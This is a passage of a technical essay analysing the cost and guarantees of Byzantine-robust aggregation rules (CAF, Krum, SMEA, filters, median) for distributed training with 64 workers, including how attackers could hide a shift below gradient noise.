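The small table can be computed from the Gram matrix, which shard owners can add up as they do for Krum. Computing all 2,080 inner products takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.017% of a training step. CAF then needs at most 2f = 12 rounds, each taking around a million operations on the small table. Changing the weights doesn't require rereading the full updates, and the owners finish with a single weighted sum. The traffic, the memory for separate pieces and the wait for the last layer are the same as for Krum.

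RandEigen's projection would be slower here than computing the Gram matrix, because a dense projection takes about 77 times as many operations. It would also leave each update with about 2,500 numbers, far more than the 63 directions in which the updates can vary. Projection makes more sense with thousands of updates.

Even SMEA becomes feasible for small f. It checks the same 75 million subsets as minimum-diameter averaging, but finding the largest variance in each requires only a 58 by 58 table. At roughly 300,000 operations per subset, the search takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations, fewer than computing the Gram matrix requires.

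The claimed bottleneck therefore doesn't exist when n is far smaller than d. Choudhary and colleagues themselves say in footnotes that approximate methods can find the top direction in about n²d operations, which is also what computing the Gram matrix takes. The current text of *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) still describes CAF's d³ scaling as a bottleneck for today's high-dimensional models, although Allouah and colleagues also give a version of CAF that avoids forming the covariance matrix.

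### What the guarantee is worth with 64 workers

Having few workers lets strong rules run with little computation, but it also makes their guarantee much weaker than "independent of d" implies. The bound depends on λ, the largest variance among the updates that honest workers actually sent, and λ can grow with d.

The following estimate is a derivation, not a published result for this model. Suppose the noise is independent across parameters, with standard deviation σ in each. Along any direction fixed in advance, honest updates vary by only σ. But 58 honest updates have a total squared spread of about σ²d, and they differ from their mean in at most 57 directions. The spread is nearly equal in all of these directions, so

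$$\lambda\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-f}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{58},\qquad \sqrt\lambda\approx 34{,}700\,\sigma .$$

CAF's bound on the bias is then 0.88 × 34,700σ, or about 30,500σ. For a fixed number of workers it still grows with √d.

A weak rule's error can be proportional to the total spread, which is 57 times as large as λ. If both rules have the same κ, the strong rule's bound is smaller by a factor of

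$$\sqrt{57}\approx 7.5,\qquad\text{not}\qquad \sqrt d\approx 265{,}000 .$$

Switching from total spread to largest variance can't gain more than this for any kind of noise, because the largest of 57 variances is at least their average. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) puts the possible improvement from the stricter criterion at √d, which is possible only with more honest workers than parameters.

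Published theory does contain the same effect in a different setting. The 2023 and 2025 papers by Allouah and colleagues study workers who protect their data by adding independent random noise to every parameter. In both convergence theorems, the contribution of this noise to the attackers' effect is multiplied by

$$1+\frac{d}{n-f},$$

which is 1.2 billion in the running example. The 2025 paper also finds that replacing CAF with the trimmed mean makes the error rate n times worse. That rate concerns the training loss, which behaves like a squared distance, so it agrees with a gain of about √n in the bias.

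A gain of this size can still matter. In the 2025 experiments, Allouah and colleagues trained a model with 431,080 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, using 10 honest workers and five attackers, all with privacy noise. When the attackers trained on wrong labels, accuracy reached about 90% with CAF and just above 50% with the best of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The attacks were not designed to evade the filter.

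### An attack that stays below the noise

Bounds describe the worst case, so it helps to calculate what one attack would do. Suppose six attackers use the uniform shift from *A Little Is Enough*. Their updates contain no noise, so the variance they cause can stay hidden below the largest variance due to honest noise. The formula for the filter's maximum shift gives these results for independent noise:

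| Rule | Shift of the output in each parameter | Length of the whole shift |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.13σ | 35,000σ |
| Filter with threshold 9λ | 0.13σ | 34,000σ |
| Filter with threshold √20 λ | 0.09σ | 24,000σ |
| CAF | 0.04σ | 11,000σ |

CAF reduces the shift to about a third of the median's. A filter with the loosest recommended threshold gains almost nothing, because it accepts all six attackers and returns the plain mean. The attackers would do worse against CAF if they added the shift to ordinary noisy gradients, because their common direction would then have the most variance and CAF would detect it.

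Real gradient noise is correlated, which reduces the strong rule's advantage. Suppose half of the total spread lies in ten equally noisy directions and the rest is spread evenly. The largest variance is then about 6% of the total, instead of 1.7%, and the rule's advantage in the bound falls from 7.5 to about 4. If all the noise lies in one direction, the advantage disappears.

Attackers can also hide in the quiet directions. The filter compares every direction with the same largest variance, so one very noisy direction gives them more room in all the quiet ones. By the formula above, once a single direction contains about 16% of the total spread, CAF can let through as large a shift as the median does. Measuring how a large language model's gradient noise is distributed across directions would therefore be a better way to judge the value of a strong rule than looking at d.

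The same arithmetic limits how much chunking can raise the bound. If each chunk has a filter suited to its own noise, the squared bound for the whole update is proportional to the sum of the chunks' largest variances. That sum can't exceed the total spread, which is at most 57 times the largest variance of the whole update. Cutting the update into 70 million chunks can therefore raise the bound by a factor of at most 7.5, rather than about 8,400, the square root of the number of chunks.

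With independent noise, the increase is even smaller. A standard result on random matrices gives a largest variance of about $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{C/58})^2$ in a chunk of C parameters. For chunks of 1,000, the combined bound is only 24% higher than for the whole update, and for 80 equal layers the difference is below 0.1%. The increase may be larger in practice, particularly if the noise in each layer has its own dominant direction. Filtering layer by layer would save as much memory and waiting time as it does for Krum, but it would also let an attacker rejected on one layer influence the others.
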